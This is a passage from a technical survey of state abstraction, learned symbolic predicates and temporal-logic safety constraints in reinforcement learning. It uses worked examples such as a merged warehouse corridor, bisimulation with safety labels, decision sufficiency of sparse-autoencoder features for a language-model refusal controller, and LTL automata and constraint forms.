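Codes 100 and 101 represent the same situation, and their decoded pictures look identical. If every observed change becomes its own operator, the planner can get from 000 to 100 but no further, because "open" starts from 101, so it reports that the problem has no solution. If the graph stays connected, the planner may still explore the same situation many times under different codes, which slows the search.

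The same flip could make a safety rule fail. If the lava square has the codes 010 and 011 and the rule forbids only 010, the agent can enter the lava whenever the spare bit is 1.

Part of the cause was the training objective. Besides rebuilding the image, an autoencoder of this kind pays a penalty for each bit that depends on q, the probability that the bit is true:

penalty = αq − H(q) + constant, with α = log((1 − ε)/ε)

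H(q) is the entropy, which measures how random the bit is and is largest at q = 0.5. The designer chooses ε, the probability that a bit should be true when the image gives no evidence either way. The usual choice, ε = 0.5, makes α zero and the penalty smallest at q = 0.5, so training pushes every spare bit towards being true half the time. With ε = 0.1, α is about 2.2 and the penalty is smallest at q = 0.1, so spare bits are usually false. Asai and colleagues adopted this choice in 2021. They also turned off the random sampling after training, so the same image always gets the same code.

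Asai and Kajino had used a similar penalty on true bits in 2019. They found that the original Latplan code had the wrong sign in front of this part of the objective. The mistake made the bits less random, and they concluded that it had been essential to Latplan's early success.

A test of the new penalty gave the planner every valid change in each puzzle, so that only unstable codes could cause failures. On images without noise, the planner solved all 100 problems with or without the penalty. On very noisy images, it solved 14 problems without the penalty when the codes had 36 bits, and 6 each when they had 64 or 100 bits. With the penalty, it solved 43, 48 and 33 respectively, a large improvement, though more than half of the noisy problems still failed. The penalty can also be too strong for a small network, and with 36 bits it made the rebuilt images of some puzzles much less accurate.

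Stability requires only that different pictures of the same state share a code, so a code that assigns 000 to every image is perfectly stable but useless. Bisimulation addresses whether different states may share a code. A stable bit can also have the wrong meaning, as happens in reasoning shortcuts.

### Predicates that people and models propose

Latplan's bits take no objects as arguments, so robots that handle many objects need predicates such as on(cup, table) instead. Much of the research on learning such predicates concerns bilevel planning, in which one search chooses a sequence of operators and another fills in physical details such as the angle of a grasp.

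People can supply the predicates and let the robot learn the rest. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), a robot learns skills from demonstrations. Each skill reaches given effects from given preconditions. For example, one skill makes Grasped(robot, stick) true when HandEmpty(robot) holds. This reverses the approach of Konidaris and colleagues, who took the skills as given and derived the symbols.

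If the robot must also find the predicates, it needs a source of candidates and a way to score them. An early system by Jetchev, Lang and Toussaint, which Konidaris and colleagues discuss, searched for predicates that made the results of actions predictable while keeping the model small. It found small sets of symbols in real-world data, but the large number of possible predicates made the search difficult.

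Foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of text and images, can narrow that search. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) learns symbolic world models with the help of vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses the knowledge in foundation models to discover predicates for bilevel planning. A vision-language model can also serve as the labelling function. To decide whether on(cup, table) is true, the program gives the model a camera image and the question "Is the cup on the table?" *ViPlan* (2025) is a benchmark for planning from images with symbolic predicates and vision-language models.

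Scoring predicates this way can discard ones that matter for safety. In the grid example, suppose a model generates the candidates holding(agent, key), locked(door), left_of(key, agent) and on_lava(agent). In the demonstrations, the agent sometimes crosses the lava and sometimes walks around it, and it opens the door both times. A score that rewards accurate prediction and a small model would keep holding(agent, key), because "open" fails without the key. It would drop on_lava(agent), along with left_of(key, agent), because being on lava doesn't help predict whether either skill will succeed. Deriving symbols from skills gives the same result by a different method.

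One practical advantage is that the rejected candidate has a name. A person reading the list can insist on keeping on_lava(agent), whereas someone looking at Latplan's bits would not know which to keep. But the name doesn't guarantee that the test behind it is correct. In Shindo and colleagues' experiments, "left of ladder" kept its readable name after its learned meaning had become wrong.

*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) goes further by learning both predicates and skills from raw demonstrations. Its authors believe it is the first system to learn the two together in a form that supports planning. Such a system depends even more on what the demonstrations contain, because no designer lists the skills or predicates beforehand.

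### How a planner and a learner divide the work

Once an agent has symbols, a planner can choose which subgoals to pursue and a reinforcement learner can learn how to reach them. This helps most when rewards are rare. In the first part of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns 100 points for picking up a key and 300 for opening a door, with no rewards in between. Doing both takes more than 200 correct moves, which an agent exploring at random will hardly ever make.

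*SDRL* (2018) divides this stretch into 13 subtasks, such as picking up the key. The planner selects a sequence of subtasks, and a deep reinforcement learner practises each one separately. Finishing a subtask earns a bonus of 1, so the learner gets feedback long before the game awards any points. The planner also favours subtasks that the agent hasn't tried yet. After about 1.5 million samples, the agent reliably earned all 400 points by carrying out seven subtasks in order.

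*TDM* (2021) divides the work in a similar way and also reached 400 points. In its experiments, hDQN, a hierarchical version of DQN that ties each subtask to an object, did not reliably reach 400 even after TDM's results had stabilised. In TDM, a subtask also specifies the symbolic conditions in which it can start, so the planner can reuse a skill that the agent learned as part of a different plan.

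Neither result shows that an agent can discover symbols in Montezuma's Revenge. People wrote SDRL's planning knowledge in a logical language and defined all 13 subtasks. TDM's designers programmed the mapping from game to symbols through the Atari simulator's interface. The comparison with hDQN therefore measures how much a good human-made description of the game helps.

Other hybrids learn part of the description. In a system that Xu and Fekri (2022) present in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Following Temporal Logic Specifications*, a user states which rooms a robot should visit and in what order, without necessarily knowing which doors are locked. The robot has to work out what the instruction leaves unsaid. It made 50 random runs of up to 100 steps each through a 4 × 4 arrangement of rooms, and from these it learned rules such as the following:

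- FromTo(X, Y). Preconditions: At(X), Lock(X, Y, C), hasKey(C). Effects: At(Y), Visited(Y), Connect(X, Y), not Lock(X, Y, C).

C stands for a colour, so under this rule the robot can pass a locked door if it holds a key of the same colour. The planner can then add a trip to fetch the key, even though the user never mentioned one. People supplied all the predicates in the rule, and the robot learned how to combine them. The simulator also returned the robot to its previous state whenever an action failed, which a physical robot could not count on after a dangerous mistake.

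A subgoal controls where a skill ends, but not what happens on the way. *SAGE* (2022), another hybrid whose designers supply the planning model, gives the learner the game's own reward plus a bonus for completing the current step. SDRL subtracts 1 from the reward when the player loses a life. As with the lava penalty, other rewards can outweigh this penalty.

### What the designers supplied

Descriptions of these systems often say that they learn symbolic representations. The following table separates what the designers provided from what the systems learned.

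| System | Supplied in advance | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure Game agent (Konidaris and colleagues) | Nine skills; nine state variables, including the positions of key and treasure | 30 symbols; 345 rules |
| Bottle-moving robot (Konidaris and colleagues) | Ten skills; visual tags that showed the skills where handles and objects were; the choice of training actions | Symbols and operators for the skills |
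| Latplan (Asai and colleagues) | Image pairs one action apart; the number of bits (50, 100 or 300); a limit of 6,000 actions | The meaning of each bit; actions with preconditions and effects |
| *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* | Predicates; demonstrations | Skills that achieve symbolic effects |
| *SDRL* | Symbols, planning rules and 13 subtasks | How to carry out each subtask; which sequence earns most |
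| Room-visiting robot (Xu and Fekri) | Objects, predicates, operator names and the labelling function | Rules for when and how the operators work |

Latplan starts with the least knowledge about its tasks, and its symbols are the hardest to use in a safety rule. SDRL and the room-visiting robot have readable symbols because people wrote them. Vision-language models may reduce the work of writing symbols, but the names they generate come from text that people wrote, and someone still has to check that each predicate is true in the right situations.

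Even when the skills are learned too, the symbols still depend on them. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) combines a robot program that sets its own goals and learns skills to achieve them with the symbol-learning method of Konidaris and colleagues. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) proposes alternating between learning skills and learning symbols, so that new skills lead to new symbols and the symbols support more abstract skills. In both cases, a hazard that affects none of the skills would again have no symbol.

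People can try to name learned symbols afterwards, as Konidaris and colleagues did by drawing typical scenes for each one. Naming is harder if a symbol mixes several facts. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022), a robot moved plates between fixed positions and learned symbols from its skills. No single symbol gave a plate's location, so people had to look at combinations of symbols to find it. A rule about where the blue plate may go would have to refer to the same combinations.

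## Which states an abstraction may merge

When a planning method has no symbol for lava, it puts states with lava and states without it in the same cell. Researchers have worked out in detail what states must have in common before a planner can merge them without losing reward. Their guarantees extend to safety only if merged states must also agree on whether the hazard is present, which the usual definitions don't require.

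### What merged states must share

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the existing methods into five classes by what two states must share before a method merges them. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three authors, summarises what each class preserves for an agent that plans in the merged model and for one that runs Q-learning with a single set of Q-values per cell. The table starts with the strictest requirement.

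| Merged states must share | Planning in the merged model | Q-learning on the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each cell | Optimal | Optimal |
| Q-values of all actions under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Q-values of all actions under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal choices, but the values may never settle if the agent's behaviour keeps changing |
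| The best action | Can fail | Can fail |

A small example shows why sharing a best action is not enough to justify merging two states. A robot at a fork can go to a left room with a parcel worth 10 or a right room with a parcel worth 2, and a coin worth 1 lies on the way to the right room. Going left earns 10 and going right earns 3. The best action in either room is "pick up", so an abstraction based only on best actions merges the rooms. The planner then assigns both rooms the same value, between 2 and 10. The coin makes the right-hand route look better by 1 whatever that value is, so the robot goes right.

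Walsh and colleagues illustrate the classes with a grid task in which a state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can advance the counter, for a fixed penalty of 1, or the colour, for a penalty that rises with the colour's number. An abstraction that preserves the best policy's Q-values for all actions must keep X, Y and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value needs only X and Y. One that preserves only the best action keeps only X, and planning with X alone gives a worse policy.

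The colour matters only for an action that the best policy never takes. Dropping it makes the state space smaller without reducing the achievable reward, but can seriously compromise safety, because an agent takes inferior actions when it explores or when a safety rule blocks its preferred action. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value may merge states where an alternative action is harmless with states where it is dangerous.

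Looser classes can merge more states, but finding the merges is often harder. Walsh and colleagues point out that an agent must solve a task before it knows which states share optimal Q-values. Inferring states from rich observations, such as images, can add to the difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) found that if the underlying states are few enough to list in a table, a problem that is easy when the agent sees them remains easy when it must infer them. If the problem is easy only because many states share optimal Q-values, the agent can need disproportionately more trials when it must infer the states than when it sees them.

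### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact equality is rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random tasks with 100 states and found that no two states had identical optimal Q-values, so exact merging saved nothing. They therefore allowed a method to merge states if the optimal Q-values of each action differ by at most a tolerance ε. The merged model gives each cell c an average reward,

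R(c, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over the detailed states s in the cell and the weights ω(s) add up to 1. It averages the transition probabilities in the same way. Abel and colleagues place no other restriction on the weights.

An agent that follows the merged model's best policy in the real task may lose some reward compared with the truly best policy. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss from any starting state is at most

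2ε / (1 − γ)²

Averaging Q-values that differ by up to ε can put the merged model's Q-values off by as much as ε/(1 − γ), since errors accumulate over future steps. The model may overestimate one action and underestimate another, so a single choice can lose up to twice that amount of value. The agent makes such a choice at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ), giving a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

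The bound is loose when the agent looks far ahead. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, which makes the bound 800ε. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20 in total, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below 0.025. They also give a bound for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities, rather than Q-values, differ by at most ε:

2ε (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

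|S| is the number of detailed states. It appears because small errors in the probability of reaching each cell can add up over all the cells. With 100 states and the same γ, ε would have to be below about 0.000013.

In the experiments, moderate merging often lost little value. In Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers passengers, the merged model lost no value up to an ε of about 0.025. Beyond that, the value fell sharply because the cells no longer held the information the agent needed to reach its goal, and it received no reward unless it reached the goal.

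Such a bound limits only the loss of reward. In Minefield, another of the tasks, most moves earn 0.2, moving up from the top row earns 1, and stepping on a mine earns 0. Abel and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for this task, so losing 0.2 by stepping on a mine is not enough by itself to prevent two states from being merged. The resulting policy still earned almost as much as the best one, but they measured only reward and the number of cells, not how often the agent stepped on a mine. If a hazard has no effect on reward, the agent can walk into it even when ε and the bound are both zero.

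### Bisimulation with and without safety labels

The strictest requirement in the table is known as bisimulation. Two states s and t may share a cell only if, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(t, a)
P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every cell C

where P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state lies in C. The second condition compares futures only by cell, so it ignores any difference that never affects a reward. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the name to the idea that two equivalent problems can simulate each other, because anything the agent can do in one it can also do in the other.

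*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2020) uses as an example a grid called Column World, with 30 rows and 3 columns. The agent earns 1 for each action it takes in the right column and 0 elsewhere. The row makes no difference, so bisimulation reduces the 90 states to three, one per column. The team's neural network had room for six cells and divided the three columns among all six. The result is still a bisimulation, though not the smallest one. Splitting a column wastes effort, as Latplan's duplicate codes do, but loses no information about reward.

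Now suppose a person stands on one square near the middle of the central column, and the rewards and the agent's movements stay the same. The three cells remain valid, and no rule written over them can single out that square. A safety rule needs a third condition, which is that merged states carry the same safety labels:

L(s) = L(t)

Giving the labelled square its own cell means other squares need their own cells too. The square above it needs one because it is the only square from which a single "down" leads to the person. The next square up needs another because it takes two moves down. Each square in the grid has its own shortest combination of moves to the person, so all 90 states end up in separate cells and the abstraction does not reduce the number of states.

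Predicting every future collision exactly requires splitting the states this finely. A robot that only has to refuse the last step before a collision needs to recognise just the four squares next to the person. How finely to split the states therefore depends on the safety rule, but any split has to be based on the label.

Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, treat safety as a true-or-false property of what the agent observes in a state. They require merged states to have the same observation and the same probabilities of reaching each cell, or group of merged states. Then, if the agent never leaves a set of cells and every observation in that set is safe, the same is true of the corresponding set of detailed states. If the observation contains only the reward, however, the theory can transfer statements about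 reward to the detailed states, but not statements about people. Requiring only equal values is weaker still because, as Zhang and colleagues note, two states can have the same value although their rewards and futures differ, if the differences cancel in the sum.

Most learning methods use the version without labels. Some deep agents learn an approximate bisimulation by training a network to predict rewards and the next abstract state. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that such methods may struggle when rewards are rare. A hazard that never changes the reward is an extreme case of this problem, because nothing in the training signal reflects it.

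Planning with skills can hide even more. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) defines bisimulation for agents that choose among skills instead of single actions. Merged states must allow the same skills, and each skill must earn the same expected reward and lead to the same cells with the same discounted probabilities. The paper proves that these merges stay valid when the agent chains its skills into longer ones, and that longer skills can make further merges possible. In its navigation tests, the planner needed less information as skills grew longer, because the skills handled the details of the robot's body. Planning therefore takes less computation, but if a collision during a skill doesn't lower the reward, it disappears from the model, like the lava on the way to the door.

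### The merged corridor

Suppose a warehouse robot can enter one corridor from state u and another from state v. In both states, "forward" takes the robot to the far end with the same probability and earns the same reward. But a person is standing in the corridor at u, and the robot hits them if it moves forward. The collision neither stops the robot nor lowers its reward, so an abstraction that preserves only rewards and transitions merges u and v.

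Suppose an engineer then adds a risk estimate to the merged model, using records in which u makes up 1% of the visits to the cell:

risk of "forward" = 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0% = 1%

A safety specification that allows a 5% risk of collision permits "forward", since the average risk across u and v is 1%. That average is correct, but the collision is certain in u and impossible in v.

A new policy can make the average wrong as well. Suppose the route to u is one step shorter. The merged model treats the two corridors as equal, so a planner that maximizes reward would favor u. If half of the robot's visits to the cell are now to u, the risk that "forward" hits the person rises from 1% to 50%. A check that still uses the recorded 1% would approve the new policy.

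The weakness lies in the weights ω. What happens after a cell depends on which of its states the agent is in, as *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) points out, and the policy determines how often the agent is in each. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives an example in which this reverses the ranking of two actions, when only the immediate reward counts:

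| | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| Action β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Action α earns more reward in both states. But an agent that always chooses α stays in state 0 and gets an average reward of 1/6, while one that always chooses β spends half its time in each state and gets an average of 1/4. If an abstraction merges the two states into one cell, β looks better.

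Some methods let the abstraction depend on the policy to get a smaller model. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights differences between states by how often a policy visits them. In one of its examples, an endless chain of states collapses into a single cell if the policy always moves right, but not if it always moves left. This trade-off can be worthwhile when the goal is reward, but it is dangerous for rare hazards, because the less often the current policy meets a hazard, the less that hazard affects which states the method merges.

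### Split the cell, assume the worst or keep the average

There are three ways to treat the corridor cell.

| Remedy | Risk of "forward" in the model | If half the visits are to u | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cell | 100% in u, 0% in v | Still correct | More states, and the robot must be able to tell u from v |
| Assume the worst | 100% in the whole cell | Never too low | The robot may not move forward in v either |
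| Keep the average | 1% | True risk is 50% | No protection when the policy changes |

Splitting is the best remedy if the robot can detect the person. It need not separate as many states as labelled bisimulation does, because a model used only to check safety can ignore rewards. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) merges states only if every action has the same safety cost in each and leads to the same cells with the same probabilities. When a state is a list of variables, the method keeps those that influence the cost, directly or through other variables, and drops the rest. A policy over the cells then has the same expected cost in the merged model as in the real task.

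Simão and colleagues give an example that is the reverse of the corridor. In each of three states, the agent can stay, which has no safety cost and no reward, or move, which has a safety cost of 1 and a reward of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state. All three states merge because their safety costs are identical. A planner using only the merged state can keep the number of moves within the limit, but it cannot save them for the state where the reward is 3. The paper says the abstract policy "is safe but might be suboptimal", so the algorithm can switch to a policy over the detailed states once that policy meets the cost limit in every model still consistent with the data.

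*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a looser condition, under which merged states must have the same expected future cost for every action and policy. A policy learned on the merged states then has the same expected cost in the full task. Both conditions would separate u from v, provided someone has defined a cost for hitting people.

If the robot cannot tell u from v, splitting the cell is impossible, and assuming the worst is the only remedy that holds for every policy. In the corridor, the robot would then have to refuse "forward" on the 99% of visits where it is harmless, and might never finish its job. Assuming the worst also requires knowing that the cell contains a hazard. The abstraction in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) must map every unsafe state that the agent has explored to an unsafe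 abstract state, but the method treats any state without an unsafe label as safe to explore, so it would not protect the robot at u until someone had labelled u as unsafe.

The average is acceptable if the policy is fixed or if there is a limit on how much the distribution of visits can shift. With a 5% limit, the corridor check stays valid as long as u makes up no more than 5% of visits, which is five times its recorded share. If a planner can choose its own routes, nothing guarantees that u stays within 5%.

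### Decision sufficiency

Merging u and v does no harm if the robot should stop in both for some other reason. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, October 2026) gives a way to measure whether a merge forces bad decisions. Li and Shen study a controller that decides whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller's only information about a situation is a few features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a language model's internal activity using relatively few active features at a time. Situations with identical features form a cell, and the controller has to treat them all alike.

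A set of features is decision-sufficient if the best possible controller that uses it has the same average loss as the best controller with full information. If a real controller does worse than that, Li and Shen split the excess loss into three parts:

- Missing information is the extra loss of the best controller that sees only the features, compared with the best one that sees everything.
- Restricted rules add loss if the designer allows only certain kinds of controller, such as those that combine the features linearly.
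- Fitting error is the remaining loss because training did not find the best controller of the allowed kind.

For a finite number of cells, the loss from missing information is easy to compute. It is the total loss when each cell uses the single choice with the lowest average loss, minus the loss from choosing the best response in every situation separately. In one test with the language model Qwen2.5 and 16 features, the loss was 0.338 with full information and 0.466 for the trained controller. Missing information accounted for 0.060 of the difference, restricted rules for 0.047 and fitting error for 0.022. Allowing the controller to combine features in pairs reduced the loss from restricted rules to 0.007. Training on all 144 available situations instead of 16 reduced the average fitting error from 0.130 to zero, but neither change can recover information that the features lack.

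One of Li and Shen's examples resembles the corridor. Two requests to the model SmolLM2 fell under the same policy, and both features were off for each. One asked for a legitimate letter about a meeting, the other for fabricated documents. Assisting had a loss of 0 for the letter and 0.8 for the fabricated documents, while refusing had losses of 0.525 and 0.1. With full information, the best choice is to assist with the letter and refuse the fabrication, for an average loss of 0.05. If both requests must get the same response, the best choice is to refuse, for an average loss of 0.3125.

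Checking pairs of states is not always enough. Consider three states in the same cell, with these losses:

| State | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

States 1 and 2 can share "ask" without loss, as can states 1 and 3 with "assist" and states 2 and 3 with "refuse", but no single response suits all three states. Picking each response with probability 1/3 gives every state an expected loss of 1/3, and no other mixture has a smaller worst case. Bisimulation avoids this problem because it relies on equality, which is transitive, so if s matches t and t matches w, then s matches w. Sharing one of several best actions is not transitive. Li and Shen prove that with m possible responses, any group of states with no shared best response contains a group of at most m states that also has none, so with three responses it is enough to check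 pairs and triples.

The main measurement used 96 situations from policy areas not used to choose the features. Two people rated SmolLM2's responses for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, accuracy and overall quality. Even when the controller also received the text of the governing policy, two on/off features left information gaps of 0.1166 and 0.1082 for two separately trained autoencoders. Each gap is about a third of a point on the 0-to-3 rating scale, and training the controller better could not remove it on these data.

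The result applies only to those particular features. Three labels would be enough to mark the best response in every situation, and two on/off features can encode four labels, so a different pair could in principle be enough. The method ranked features one at a time instead of searching for the best pair. The audit also does not show where information was lost. It could have been lost in the language model, in the autoencoder, or when the method selected features and reduced them to on or off. With more features, many of the gaps shrank to zero, but only on the situations tested, where a controller can memorise an answer for each combination of feature values.

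The data are also limited to synthetic situations that cover a single response each, and the human ratings apply to one recorded response per situation and choice. Picking the lowest of several noisy ratings can distort the gap, and the reported confidence intervals do not account for rating errors. The three-state conflict is a constructed example. Li and Shen searched for a natural one in their language-model data, but their best candidate failed when they repeated the test.

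Another limit matters more for safety. The gap is an average over a fixed set of situations, so it depends on visit frequencies, just as the corridor's risk does. Suppose "forward" has a loss of 1 in u and 0 in v, and "stop" has 0 in u and 0.2 in v. If u makes up 1% of visits, the gap is only 0.01, but at 50% it is 0.1. Li and Shen also define a measure that does not depend on frequencies. It is the lowest worst-case loss that a shared choice can achieve, counting only the loss above each state's own minimum. In the corridor, the robot achieves it by stopping with probability 5/6, which gives an expected loss of 1/6 in both states. They prove that this measure equals the largest gap that any visit frequencies could produce.

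The loss has another limit because it puts harm and usefulness on one scale, as the lava penalty did. A robot that stops with probability 5/6 still hits the person on one in six visits to u, on average. Li and Shen's human ratings also use a single scale, with safety making up 30% of the score. They describe this score as a rating of quality, not the probability of an unsafe event, so a small gap does not show that a controller stays within a safety limit.

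## What safety rules can and cannot say in temporal logic

Before a program can check a safety limit, someone has to write it in a formal language. In reinforcement learning the usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying how computer programs should behave over time. LTL can express rules about order, such as "don't do A before B", which a cost function on single states can't. But LTL can't express every rule, and for some rules it can express, no fixed number of trials is enough for an agent to reliably learn to follow them.

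### Operators and safety formulas

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, the sequence of label sets that the labelling function produces as the agent moves. If the agent in the key-and-door grid fetches the key and walks straight through the lava to the door, the trace is:

∅, ∅, {has_key}, {has_key}, {has_key, on_lava}, {has_key}, {has_key, at_door}

Formulas join propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with four operators for time.

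| Formula | Read as | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the next step |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |

The trace above satisfies F at_door but violates G ¬on_lava. Standard LTL describes infinite traces, while a variant called LTLf covers traces that end. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses LTLf for a grid with bombs, where G ¬bomb ∧ F goal means "never touch a bomb and reach the goal".

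A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and calls such a prefix a bad prefix. For G ¬on_lava, the trace above has a bad prefix of five label sets, ending where the agent enters the lava. F at_door has no bad prefixes, since the agent may still reach the door even after a million steps. It is a liveness formula, which requires something to happen eventually.

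This technical sense of "safety" differs from the everyday one. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the traffic rule G(intersection → F green), which requires that a green light eventually follow every entry into an intersection. The rule concerns road safety, but it isn't a safety formula, because the green light could always come later. It would be one if the light had to turn green within ten steps. The difference matters in practice because a monitor can catch every violation of a safety formula at a definite moment.

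### From a sentence to an automaton

Take the rule "do not enter the lab before picking up the badge". Let lab be true while the robot is in the lab, and badge at the step when it picks up the badge. The obvious translation is ¬lab U badge, but "until" requires the badge pickup to happen at some point. A robot that stayed in the hall forever would violate the formula, although it never broke the rule. The correct version allows for this case:

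(¬lab U badge) ∨ G ¬lab

This is a safety formula. It allows both propositions to become true at the same step, which may happen if the badge hangs just inside the lab. The English sentence leaves open whether that is acceptable. An engineer who wants to forbid it would replace badge with badge ∧ ¬lab.

A program can check the rule with a finite automaton, a machine that has a few states and reads the trace one label set at a time. Every safety formula has an automaton that recognises exactly its bad prefixes. This one needs three states:

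| Current state | Reads neither | Reads badge | Reads lab without badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no badge yet | stay in 0 | go to 1 | go to 2 |
| 1: badge picked up | stay in 1 | stay in 1 | stay in 1 |
| 2: rule broken | stay in 2 | stay in 2 | stay in 2 |

Here are two traces, with the automaton's state after each step:

| Step | Trace A | State | Trace B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | 0 | ∅ | 0 |
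| 2 | {badge} | 1 | {lab} | 2 |
| 3 | ∅ | 1 | {badge} | 2 |
| 4 | {lab} | 1 | {lab} | 2 |

Trace A obeys the rule, but trace B breaks it at step 2, and picking up the badge afterwards doesn't undo the violation. At step 4 both robots are in the lab with the same label, so a cost function that depended only on the current label would give both the same cost.

### The product with the MDP

A policy that looks only at the robot's position has the same difficulty, because whether the robot may walk from the hall into the lab depends on what it did earlier. The standard remedy is to pair each state s of the MDP with a state q of the automaton. In this product, the transition probabilities are

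P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

where L is the labelling function and δ gives the automaton's next state.

Suppose a badge room, a hall and a lab lie in a row, and the robot starts in the hall and picks up the badge whenever it enters the badge room. Three rooms and three automaton states make nine pairs, of which seven can occur. From (hall, 0), moving towards the lab leads to (lab, 2), while from (hall, 1) the same move leads to (lab, 1). Using these pairs as states turns the rule about history into a rule that the robot must never enter a state containing 2, which ordinary reinforcement learning methods can work with.

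The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to use the product. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) points out that a program can run the automaton beside the environment and update both at every step. The main drawback is the product's size. Ten independent rules with three automaton states each could require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for every state of the MDP.

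### Reward machines

A reward machine is the same device with rewards attached. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, and functions that give the next state and the reward for each step. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state. For the badge rule, a designer could keep the three states above, give 10 points when the robot enters the lab while the machine is in state 1, and subtract 10 when the machine moves from state 0 to state 2. A machine that reads propositions rather than raw states works on any map with the same propositions.

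A penalty can fail even when no other reward outweighs it, because discounting makes late violations count for less. Suppose each violation carries a penalty of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a run ends when the robot breaks the rule. One policy breaks the rule on the first step in 90% of runs and never in the rest. Another breaks it on the twentieth step of every run. The expected penalty is 0.9 for the first policy and 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83 for the second, so the second scores better even though it always ends up breaking the rule.

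Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of safety rules into discounted rewards guarantees that a nearly optimal policy for the rewards is also nearly optimal for the rules. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves, however, that a translation to long-run average reward can preserve the best policies for any LTL formula, provided that the rewards come from a reward machine. This is impossible in general with rewards that ignore history.

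### Four forms of constraint

An engineer can also keep the rule separate from the reward, but must then decide how strictly to apply it. Suppose a delivery robot can do its round in three ways, and N is the number of steps per run it spends in the lab without having picked up the badge.

| Policy | Reward | Runs that break the rule | Average N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the badge first | 6 | none | 0 |
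| Squeeze past the open lab door | 9 | 4%, for ten steps each | 0.4 |
| Cut through a corner of the lab when the hall is busy | 10 | 30%, for one step each | 0.3 |

The four usual forms of constraint lead to different choices:

| Form | Policies it allows | Best allowed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never break the rule | Fetch | Fetch |
| Break it with probability at most 5% | Fetch, squeeze | Squeeze |
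| Keep the average N at or below 0.35 | Fetch, cut | Cut |
| Subtract 5 points for each step in N | All three | Cut |

The probability limit caps the share of runs that break the rule, however long the violations last, while the cost budget caps the average of N, the number of violating steps in a run, even if those steps all come from a few runs. A budget can also enforce a probability limit, because N is at least 1 in every run that breaks the rule. Keeping the average N at or below 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of runs break the rule, but it would exclude squeezing past the door, which meets the 5% limit. No penalty weight would make squeezing the best option, because cutting the corner gets more reward and has a lower average N.

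A probability limit is written as P≥0.95[φ], which means that a run satisfies φ with probability at least 0.95. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025), an office robot must deliver coffee and avoid a decoration, each with probability at least 0.9. Because these requirements are separate, the robot could meet both even if it delivered coffee and avoided the decoration in the same run only 80% of the time.

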